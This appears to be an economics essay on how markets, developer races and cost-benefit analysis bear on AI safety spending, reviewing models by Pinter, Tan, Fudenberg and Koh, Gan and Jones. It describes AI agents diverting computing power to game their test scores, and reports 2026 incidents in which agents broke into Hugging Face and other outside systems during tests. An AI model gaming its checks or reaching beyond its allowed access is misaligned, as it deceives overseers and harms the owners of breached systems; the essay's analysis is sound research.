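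Investors can also fear a disaster without share prices showing it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives an example in which an AI accident would halve everyone's income. Shares would pay half as much after the accident, but people would be poorer and would value each dollar more. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption, they would value it exactly twice as much. The two effects cancel, so if production before the accident is unchanged, the price of shares in the whole economy is the same whether the chance of the accident is 1% or 30%.

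Safe bonds pay the same after an accident, when people need the money most, so fear of an accident makes them more valuable and lowers their yields. The prices in Pinter's model imply that a 1% chance of an accident that halves incomes lowers the yield on a one-year bond by about one percentage point. A 1% chance of extinction would raise it by about as much, because nobody would be left to collect. A fall in yields could therefore mean less fear of extinction or more fear of a disaster that people would survive. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that greater uncertainty about growth explained the falls, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but not enough to rule it out.

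Extinction risk is also hard to infer from prices because well-informed traders have little to gain by correcting them. A trader who thinks the market underestimates the risk of a drought can buy wheat and profit if the drought comes, but no one can collect on a bet after extinction. A trader who thinks the market underestimates extinction risk can borrow now and spend the money while she is alive, or she can bet that other investors will become frightened before the end and push interest rates up. The second bet may lose money for years even if she is right about the danger.

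The incidents of 2026 are hard to use as a test of market pricing, even though Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission have exact dates. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised their money privately, so they have no daily share price, and a value agreed in a funding round months later reflects everything else that changed in between, including sales. A valuation could rise after an incident even if investors thought the incident harmful, because they might expect profits to grow faster than the risk.

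Even a daily price would probably not have settled the matter. Suppose a company's investors want a return of 10% a year, and an incident convinces them that the yearly chance of ruin is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. That doubling of the risk lowers the company's value by only about 1%. Technology shares often move more than that on days without news.

### When prices restrain the AI agents

Markets could also influence AI systems directly. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, builds a general equilibrium model, in which wages, prices and production all adjust to each other. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task. For example, an agent writing software might work on passing its tests without producing software that does what the firm needs.

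The agent cares partly about the firm's expected profit and partly about a "proxy score", such as its test results. It diverts computing power toward the score until the last unit would add as much to the score as to the share of profit the firm expects to keep. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the computing power.

Prices then provide some restraint:

1. When agents everywhere divert more capacity, less useful AI is left for production.
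2. Firms want fewer workers, because workers and useful AI make each other more productive.
3. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall.
4. With cheaper labour, each remaining unit of useful AI earns more profit.
5. An agent that cares about profit now has more reason to do useful work.

Diversion also raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income, which weakens the restraint. If a disaster is likely, the firm expects to keep less of its profit, but the agent still gets its test score. Useful work becomes less attractive by comparison, so the agent diverts more and the disaster becomes more likely still. This feedback depends on the assumption that the score is less exposed to the disaster than the profit is. If both lost the same proportion, the feedback would vanish, although diversion would still make the disaster more likely.

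The two forces can give the same economy more than one possible outcome. In one of Pinter's examples, where the disaster destroys 99% of income, agents might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. Agents mostly work if everyone expects little diversion, because profits then look safe, but they mostly chase their scores if everyone expects a lot, because profits then look likely to be lost. The 35% outcome is unstable because a small change in expectations moves the economy away from it.

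Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, for plausible numbers to find out which kind of economy is realistic. Their central answers led to a single outcome every time, with 1% to 7% of capacity diverted and a yearly chance of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%. The feedback added almost nothing. This is weak evidence, as Pinter more or less accepts. The low diversion mostly reflects what the AI models assumed, and two of the 36 scenarios they proposed had a chance of disaster of about 68% and 83%.

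The restraint also works only if the agent cares about profit and is doing work that has a market price. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. They had no customers or product, so a change in wages would have given them no reason to stop.

### Why good prices can still leave too much AI

Investors in Pinter's model fully account for the disaster when they value a firm's future income, but in the single-industry version they still build too much AI capacity. Each investor is too small to change wages or the probability of disaster, so each treats both as fixed. When they all build more, wages rise, agents have less reason to work, diversion increases and the disaster becomes more likely.

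In one numerical example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best. At that level, a further unit reduces household welfare by 0.200 and brings benefits of only 0.141. Better information would not close that gap, because nobody in the model is misinformed. A market can correctly price exposure to a disaster without charging anyone for making the disaster more likely.

This result can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose the economy makes software and consumer devices that people use together, and the agents that make devices get more capacity. They produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work then becomes more profitable for the software agents, so they divert less.

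In Pinter's example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in the first industry and 0.25% in the second. Adding a unit of capacity to the first raises total diversion by 0.63 units, while adding it to the second lowers total diversion by 0.02. People would be better off with slightly less AI in the first industry or slightly more in the second. Across 27 variations, expanding the second industry improved welfare in 25. It reduced total diversion in 14 of those, and in the other 11 the gain in production outweighed the added risk.

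The reversal occurs only if the two products are not close substitutes. When buyers can easily switch from software to devices, a shortage of software hardly raises its price, so the software agents have no new reason to work. This result is a poor basis for choosing which real industries to expand, because the choice depends on how quickly agents in each industry run out of ways to game their tests, and nobody has measured that.

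The model also covers spending on verification, which is close to safety spending. Firms can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the proxy score harder to earn dishonestly. More checking reduces diversion, but when every firm checks more, useful production grows, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. Firms in the model buy slightly too much verification when there is no risk of a common disaster. When there is, they may buy too much or too little, depending on how much checking reduces that risk.

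Welfare would rise if firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification, relative to what they choose on their own. Better checking makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output stays about the same at first, while agents divert less and the disaster becomes less likely. An individual firm has no reason to make this shift, because it would get only a tiny part of the benefit from the lower risk.

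## How competition between developers changes the choice

The developer in the $400 million example has no rivals. Competition makes safety more expensive, because spending money, computing power or time on it can let a rival finish first. Suppose being first is worth $10 billion, and each $1 million of safety spending lowers the developer's chance of being first by 0.01 percentage points. Each $1 million spent then also reduces the developer's expected winnings by $1 million, which doubles the cost of safety. The best level of spending falls from $100 million to $41 million, and it would fall to zero if the chance of being first dropped three times as fast.

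This calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation.

### Two firms and one prize

Two equally skilled firms race for a $10 billion prize. Each chooses how safe to make its system, meaning the chance that the system causes no disaster if the firm wins. If both systems are equally safe, each firm has a 50% chance of winning. Each percentage point of safety that a firm gives up raises its chance of winning by 0.625 percentage points. The loser gets nothing, and a disaster destroys the prize.

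A firm's expected winnings are the prize times its chance of winning times its safety level. Its best safety level is 40% plus half its rival's.

| Rival's safety | Firm's best safety | Chance of winning | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 56% | $5.06 billion |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | $4.00 billion |
| 60% | 70% | 44% | $3.06 billion |
| 40% | 60% | 38% | $2.25 billion |

The firm does best to cut one point of safety for every two that its rival cuts. A firm benefits from its own safety only if it wins, and the rival's cut makes winning less likely.

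The firms settle at 80%, a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its choice alone. This leaves a one-in-five chance of disaster. Both firms would prefer to be at 100%, where each could expect $5 billion instead of $4 billion. But if one firm stayed at 100%, the other could expect $5.06 billion by dropping to 90%. That gain of about 1% is enough to undo an agreement to stay at 100% if nothing enforces it.

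### The original race model

Most of this literature starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In their model, each team's score is its skill minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety determines the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that a disaster affects all firms equally because each gets zero. The two-firm example is a simplified version of the 2016 model.

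Adding firms makes the race more dangerous. If a third equal firm joins the example, each firm's chance of winning falls to a third, but cutting safety still raises that chance by as much as before. Safety settles at 53% with three firms and 40% with four.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. Suppose each of two teams has a skill level anywhere between 0 and 1.6, with all values equally likely, and full safety lowers a team's score by 1 point. If neither team knows any skill levels, both choose 80% safety, as before. If both teams know both levels, the trailing team can win only by abandoning safety, so the leader can give up only as many points for safety as it leads by. The winner's safety then averages about 51%, and is close to zero when the two are nearly equal in skill.

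The teams in this model choose once and never see what the others do, so no team can slow down in response to a rival that has slowed. This weakens the argument for secrecy that the result seems to offer.

### More firms and more money per firm

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

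They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. To see how this can happen, suppose that in the two-firm example a disaster also costs every firm $10 billion, including any firm that has left the race.

| Firms | Safety of each | Winner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | $6.0 billion |
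| 6 | 53% | $0.7 billion |
| 7 | 46% | −$0.9 billion |
| 8 | 40% | −$2.0 billion |

With seven firms, the average value of winning is negative, but a firm that quits gives up its chance at the prize and remains exposed to the others' disasters. Dziuda makes the same argument about the racing in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026). This plausibly explains why some executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it, although they might simply expect to be more careful than their rivals.

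Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, extra resources can make the outcome safer, probably because the prize is still worth protecting, while above it they make the outcome more dangerous. The same donation of computing power could therefore help in one market and do harm in another. Determining whether today's industry is above or below the critical size would require measuring both the prize and the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has done.

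### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Firms in a race have two reasons to go too fast. They want the prize, and they bear only part of the danger they create. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two. In the model, delay gives safety research time to catch up, and a firm accepts another month of it only if that month lowers the accumulated risk of catastrophe by at least

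N·r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of firms, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a firm's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each firm counts only 1/N of the danger it adds. The other term is the value of taking the prize from rivals. A common rule for all firms would require a reduction of only r, because one of them wins the prize however fast they all move.

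With three firms, Gan's numbers put the racing hurdle at 8.3% a month and the common one at 0.25%. The results are far apart:

| | Months to get through the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 18 | 75% |
| Three firms, speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule on speed | 69 | 6% |

The prize seems to explain nearly all of the gap between racing and the common rule, largely because of the model's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the firms would race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest for the prize closes 69% of the gap, rather than over 90%. If the model first makes each firm count all the danger it adds, the contest's share is smaller still. The model is more useful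 for showing how the forces combine than for measuring them.

In Gan's model, when firms must devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54%, but it would have fallen further if they had not increased their capability research.

The effect of one firm slowing down alone is less clear. The Harris School of Public Policy article says that rivals should slow too if the commitment is convincing, and the two-firm example supports this. In Gan's model with N firms, a small slowdown has this effect only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each firm keeps whether it wins or loses. This is always true with two firms. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each firm keeps, and if it is smaller, the rivals speed up.

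### When shared ruin drops out of the choice

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous disaster may not slow a race. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first or wait. AGI is worth V and is safe with probability π. Ruin costs each player D, deployment costs I, and the player that comes second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

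- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Waiting while the other deploys: SπV − (1 − π)D

The ruin term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player goes first or waits, so it doesn't affect that choice. Going first beats waiting whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). But deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

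Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, AGI is 90% likely to be safe, the loser gets nothing and ruin costs each player $1 trillion. Deploying first is better than waiting while a rival deploys if AGI is worth over $11 billion, but without a rival, deployment is worthwhile only if AGI is worth over $122 billion. If ruin costs $10 trillion, the first threshold stays at $11 billion and the second rises to about $1.1 trillion. A worse disaster therefore doesn't deter anyone from racing, and it widens the range of values at which developers would deploy only because a rival might.

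The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on Tan's assumption that the rival deploys anyway, with an equally dangerous system. If waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, and the extra time raised the chance of safety from 90% to 95%, each player's expected loss from ruin would fall by $50 billion. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the earlier decision of whether to accelerate at all. According to Tan's summary of that work, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the race has already started, so each player must assume its rival will accelerate. That may be right, but it is a claim about the rival's behaviour that does not follow from the fact that both players would share the ruin.

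The two systems also have to be equally safe. If a player thinks its own system is five percentage points less likely to cause the $1 trillion ruin, going first is worth $50 billion more to it. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. By the same formula, a player that thinks its rival's system is safer has a reason to wait.

Shared ruin also affects how safe developers choose to make their systems. In the two-firm example, if a disaster also cost each firm $1 billion, safety would settle at 88% instead of 80%. Players in Tan's model can't make this choice, because only time makes AGI safer there. Real developers can make their own systems safer even when they can't influence a rival's release date.

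### When rivals can keep to a slower pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than the firms can advance their capabilities. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities stay within what that knowledge covers, but when they exceed it, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

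Suppose a firm that races raises its own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Two racing firms then see their profits grow by 20% a year, and two pacing firms by 10%. What happens depends on the yearly rate of disaster when firms run ahead of safety:

- Below 10%, racing pays better even for the two firms together, so pacing can't last.
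- Between 10% and 20%, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm is willing to pace if the other does, but against a rival that races, it would give up 20 points of growth by slowing down.
- Above 20%, always racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival didn't.

More danger therefore encourages restraint here, whereas in Tan's model it has no effect on the decision to go first. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a steeper rise in risk makes pacing easier to sustain when risk rises with the distance ahead of safety, so that each further month of racing is more dangerous than the last. In one of their settings, though, the rise must be about two and a half times as steep to rule out racing as to make pacing possible. Between those slopes, the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do.

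Pacing also requires firms to notice cheating. A developer can race on models it has not released, and its rivals may learn of this only when it deploys them. By then it has a lead that they cannot take back. With the same numbers, and future profits discounted at 30% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the longest delay that pacing can survive:

| Yearly rate of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest detection delay |
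|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 20% or more | Pacing can survive any delay |

Quick detection matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. It makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, since joint racing can also persist at every detection delay in the table. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

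An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is more pessimistic. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow enough, they may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind before its rival noticed. When each firm thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When firms have moderate trust in each other's willingness to stop, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first.

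These results are consistent with the earlier finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how skilled their rivals are, so they know how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms instead learn what their rivals are doing, which lets them reward restraint and punish cheating.

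### Which assumptions matter most

How much safety firms choose depends heavily on what the loser gets. If the losing firm in the two-firm example received a tenth of the prize after a safe win, safety would settle at 90% instead of 80%. If it received a sixth, both firms would choose 100%. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the advantage of going first. Several developers already sell competing models side by side, so winner-takes-all is a poor description of today's market. It may fit a race to AGI better if the first system speeds up all its owner's later research.

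All these models also assume that safety slows a developer down. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes this as a trade-off between safety and performance that every competitor faces. Spending that also improves the product, such as repairing faulty practice tasks, involves no such trade-off, so competition should increase it. Competition does harm by discouraging delays, containment and research into rare disasters, which take time and which customers hardly notice. A developer under pressure from rivals could therefore spend more on safety in total while becoming less prepared for the accidents that account for most of the expected loss.

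Most of these models count only the danger from the winner's or the leader's system. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, if a losing developer's AI can also cause a catastrophe, a pause by both sides can become the only equilibrium. Each developer that keeps going then adds its own danger, whether or not it wins. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so a system can do damage without winning the race or even reaching the market.

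### What developers' conduct shows

There is little direct evidence on whether developers cut back on safety when rivals do. Tan points out that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. This suggests that OpenAI's commitment to safety weakened, but it doesn't show that a rival's behaviour was the cause. To test for that effect, researchers would need a case where one developer changed its safety spending for a reason that didn't affect the others, and could then look at how the others responded.

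The 2026 pauses don't show whether developers respond to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training that summer without any known agreement between them, which counts against the simplest race story, where nobody ever slows down while rivals continue. But both had just found that their own agents had broken into outside systems, so each may have been reacting only to its own accidents. The model with a single developer explains this well enough, since an accident that raises the estimated loss also raises the best level of spending. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was following a competitor when it reassigned its engineers in April, either.

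In *The Suicide Region*, an earlier draft of the paper on preemption, Tan (2025) predicted that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed what the players stood to gain or lose. The August pause is weak evidence against this because it lasted two weeks and affected training, whereas Tan's model is about deploying a system that permanently settles the race.

Developers' statements fit the models of pacing somewhat better. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh also report that in September Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Executives would make such statements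 if the danger were in the middle range, where each firm will pace if the others do.

The firms in the two-firm example would say the same, since both want full safety even though each would cheat on it. Bueno de Mesquita writes in the Harris School of Public Policy article that companies may support common rules because the rules would relieve the pressure from rivals. Critics suspect large developers of wanting rules that keep smaller ones out. The September calls are therefore evidence only against the idea that developers would rather race even if everyone else slowed down, and that evidence is weak because a developer gives up very little by calling for a slowdown.

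A developer's behavior once it can verify that its rivals have slowed would be much more informative. If the danger is in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the developer stays slow too, whereas in the two-firm example it takes advantage of its rivals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, won't show which of these happens. It provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, doesn't limit how fast anyone develops.

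## How much society would want spent

Someone choosing on behalf of everybody would count the deaths and losses that a developer leaves out. For the worst outcomes, they would have to decide how much it is worth spending to lower the chance that everyone dies. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, at first thought this question was too open-ended for standard economics, but later decided that he could make progress on it with a simple model.

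### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, imagines a society where everyone has the same income. They spend an amount x of it on safety and consume the rest, c. After a period of about ten years, there is a single chance, δ(x), of a catastrophe that kills everyone. More spending makes δ(x) smaller. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, people go on to live the rest of their lives, which are worth V. Society chooses x to maximise

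u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

Here u(c) is the benefit people get from what they consume, and β discounts the future. At the best x, the last dollar of safety spending costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival. This is the first-order condition from the $400 million example with lives in place of dollars. If s is the share of income spent on safety, Jones rearranges the condition as

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

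Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption.

For his low case, Jones assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, so effectiveness is 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of life at 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP, or more than $500 billion a year in the United States. In the January 2025 version of his paper, he wrote that spending at least this much was likely to be optimal, but in the March version he wrote only that it "could be". He puts no value on future generations in this calculation in either version.

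### Where the value of a life comes from

The figure of 180 is $10 million divided by $56,000, the average American's yearly consumption. Governments get numbers like $10 million from how people trade money against small risks of death. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that will kill one of them, together they are asking $10 million for one death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that US agencies rely mainly on wages in risky jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

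Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so sacrificing several percent of GDP to reduce it would have a recent precedent.

But the pandemic is a loose precedent. Jones notes that it was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that Covid clearly killed individuals and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and what the money would buy is less clear. People who stayed at home in 2020 also lowered their own risk immediately, which no one can do with AI, so the lost output of 2020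 is weak evidence of what people would pay for a programme that protects everyone a little. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison and puts US spending on preventing it at roughly 0.6% to 1.2%.

### Jones's range of results

To go beyond the low case, Jones needs a curve for δ(x). In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in every year of the decade.

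The share society would want spent falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, or if a life is worth $5 million. It is 16.9% if the catastrophe is five years away and 10.2% if twenty. Counting a future population the same size as today's raises the share to 29.5%.

The best level of spending falls to zero if the removable part of the risk is one-fifth as large as in the baseline, if spending is one-fifth as effective, or if the risk is only 0.1%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations where it was zero fell to about 13%.

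### Counting ten years of costs

Comparing costs and benefits in dollars casts doubt on these results. US GDP is about $85,000 per person. In the baseline, spending all of it for one year lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. Spending reduces risk most at the start, but even the first dollars return only about 40 cents each.

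Spending is still worthwhile in the model because its formula seems to mix two units of time. Society gives up a share of GDP in each of ten years, but the formula compares the value of life with the cost of only one year. The table shows the results with all ten years counted. All the other assumptions are Jones's, and the rows for 5% and 10% apply his formula to higher risks.

| Case | Best yearly spending, Jones's formula | With all ten years of cost counted |
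|---|---|---|
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1% risk, future generations counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

With this change, selfish spending starts only when the risk is above about 2.4%, and by a rough calculation it would be zero in most of the simulations in which the risk is at most 2%. The low case also shrinks, because its 1.8% becomes a total rather than a yearly rate. That total comes to $1,000 per American, which for 330 million people over ten years is $33 billion a year.

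Jones's broad conclusion, that even selfish people should want a lot more spent on safety, can still hold, but only if the risk is well above 1% or spending works better than his curve assumes. So it matters a great deal whether the risk is nearer 1% or 5%. In the survey Jones cites, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari questions how reliable such answers are. He lists overconfidence and sensitivity to wording among the possible biases, and quotes a critic who thinks the survey's organisers set out to cause alarm. Shulman and Thornley, who take the risk seriously, also report that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in the question. They add that one survey's 5% covered permanent and severe loss of power as well as extinction. People may not be willing to pay as much to avoid losing power as to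 avoid dying.

### Asking what would break even

A break-even analysis avoids some of these guesses by calculating how much good a programme would have to do to cover its cost, rather than estimating how much it will do. RAND has used the method on a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a discussion page in Dutch and English, describes the study as testing whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

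Suppose a programme costs $10 billion over ten years. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme breaks even by preventing 100 deaths a year. It would also break even without preventing any deaths if AI errors and fraud cost the country $50 billion a year and it reduced those losses by 2%. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could therefore still support it.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) makes a related case for safety that doesn't assume the end of the world. He expects AI accidents to recur, as they do in other complex technologies, and argues that countries should compete on the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that measure, a country that recovers well from accidents could overtake one that built the best systems first.

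Break-even results can make a programme look better than it is, because people readily believe that it will meet a low threshold. They also don't show how big the programme should be. If the first $5 billion prevented 2,000 deaths and the next $5 billion prevented none, the total benefits would still be twice the $10 billion cost, even though the second $5 billion was wasted.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

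Shulman and Thornley also argue from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They consider a package of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They think the package would lower the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes:

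1. With fewer than nine billion people alive, a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
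4. If society pays everything up front and gets the benefit only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost, even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for the value of a life, the discount rate and the timing. Their best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the main $11.8 million value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

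Pandemic measures take up most of the money in this package, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade. That $10 billion is easier to justify than the whole package. By the cautious method, it pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, but if AI poses a risk of around 1% a decade, as Shulman and Thornley's sources imply, the spending only has to remove about one part in 700 of that risk.

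The weak part of the argument is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley base this figure on considered opinion rather than data. They imagine a large set of worlds like ours and say it seems plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

### Why there is an upper limit

One reason not to spend almost everything on preventing extinction is that people value each dollar more when they have fewer left, as in Weitzman's model. This is why the best level of spending in Jones's model rises much less than tenfold when the risk rises from 1% to 10%.

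Competing dangers also limit how much society would want to spend on any one of them, as in Pindyck's example of the 12 catastrophes. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck have shown that averting every catastrophe may not be worthwhile even when averting each one alone would be. Suppose there are two threats, and removing either costs 15% of income and brings a benefit worth 20% of income at today's value of a dollar. With the same preferences as in Jones's model, giving up the first 15% hurts as much as losing 17.6% would at that value, so removing one threat is worthwhile. Giving up another 15% hurts as much as losing 25%, which is more than the benefit, so society should leave the second threat alone even though removing it would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

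Shulman and Thornley recommend spending only as much as ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, because they think voters would reject a government that gave overwhelming weight to people who might live in the future. Giving them that much weight would justify extreme sacrifices today, such as building sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, even for tiny reductions in risk.

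Stopping development may also cost less than making it safe. In an earlier model by Jones, from 2024, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, and each year of using it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. As Lashkari states the model's condition, society should stop once the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, reaches g/δ. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the threshold is 10, and the ratio today is about 6.

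How long society would continue with AI depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. With logarithmic utility, it continues for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 3, it stops after about two and a half years, after accepting a risk of about 2%. Jones explains in his August 2025 slides that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television and would prefer more years to enjoy what they have. If AI would also halve death rates, even the more cautious society would accept a 25% risk, because it would be exchanging one cause of death for another.

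Combining the two models changes the advice for large risks. The 2025 model assumes that someone will develop AI. When the risk is 10% and spending can remove only half of it, the optimal budget in that model is large but still leaves more than a 5% chance of extinction. If AI speeds up growth but doesn't lengthen lives, a society that accepts at most a 2% risk would do better not to develop it, or to wait until it could remove more of the risk, because no safety budget could bring the risk within that limit. This is the corner solution from the first section.

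### How much computing power

GDP is an awkward unit for a developer, so *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses shares of a developer's computing power instead. In its reference case, 50% goes to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers, and AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing top human experts. Computing power for more safety research has to come from one of the other two uses.

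Diverting resources to safety from capability research delays new capabilities, while diverting them from serving customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each capability arrives, but it also prolongs people's exposure to each dangerous stage and postpones the finished system.

Whether customers lose less when safety takes computing from them or from capability research depends on whether the research machines can serve customers as soon as research ends. If they can, customers' share of computing jumps from 45% to 95%, so finishing early is very valuable and safety should draw on customers' share. If they can't, a delay does little harm and capability research should give up some computing too. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after research ends, but it moves if a developer already puts most of its computing into research. Gan cites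 one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing was for something other than paying customers. At that level, customers lose less if safety draws on capability research, whether or not the machines can be reused.

Gan takes the total sacrifice as given rather than calculating the best one. In his main comparison, customers lose services worth about two months of their average use. Spending this on safety research, with more of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Early spending works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces every later danger.

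These percentages assume the same scenario as Gan's race model, so they are not forecasts. But if they were anywhere near right, the budget would be much too small. At $10 million per life, an 11-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death is worth $1.1 million to each American, far more than anyone would pay for two months of chatbots and coding agents.

### What is being spent now

Published figures on safety spending are patchy, and most measure something else. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts US federal spending on all non-defence AI research, not just safety, at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. A national commission had recommended that this spending reach $16 billion by then.

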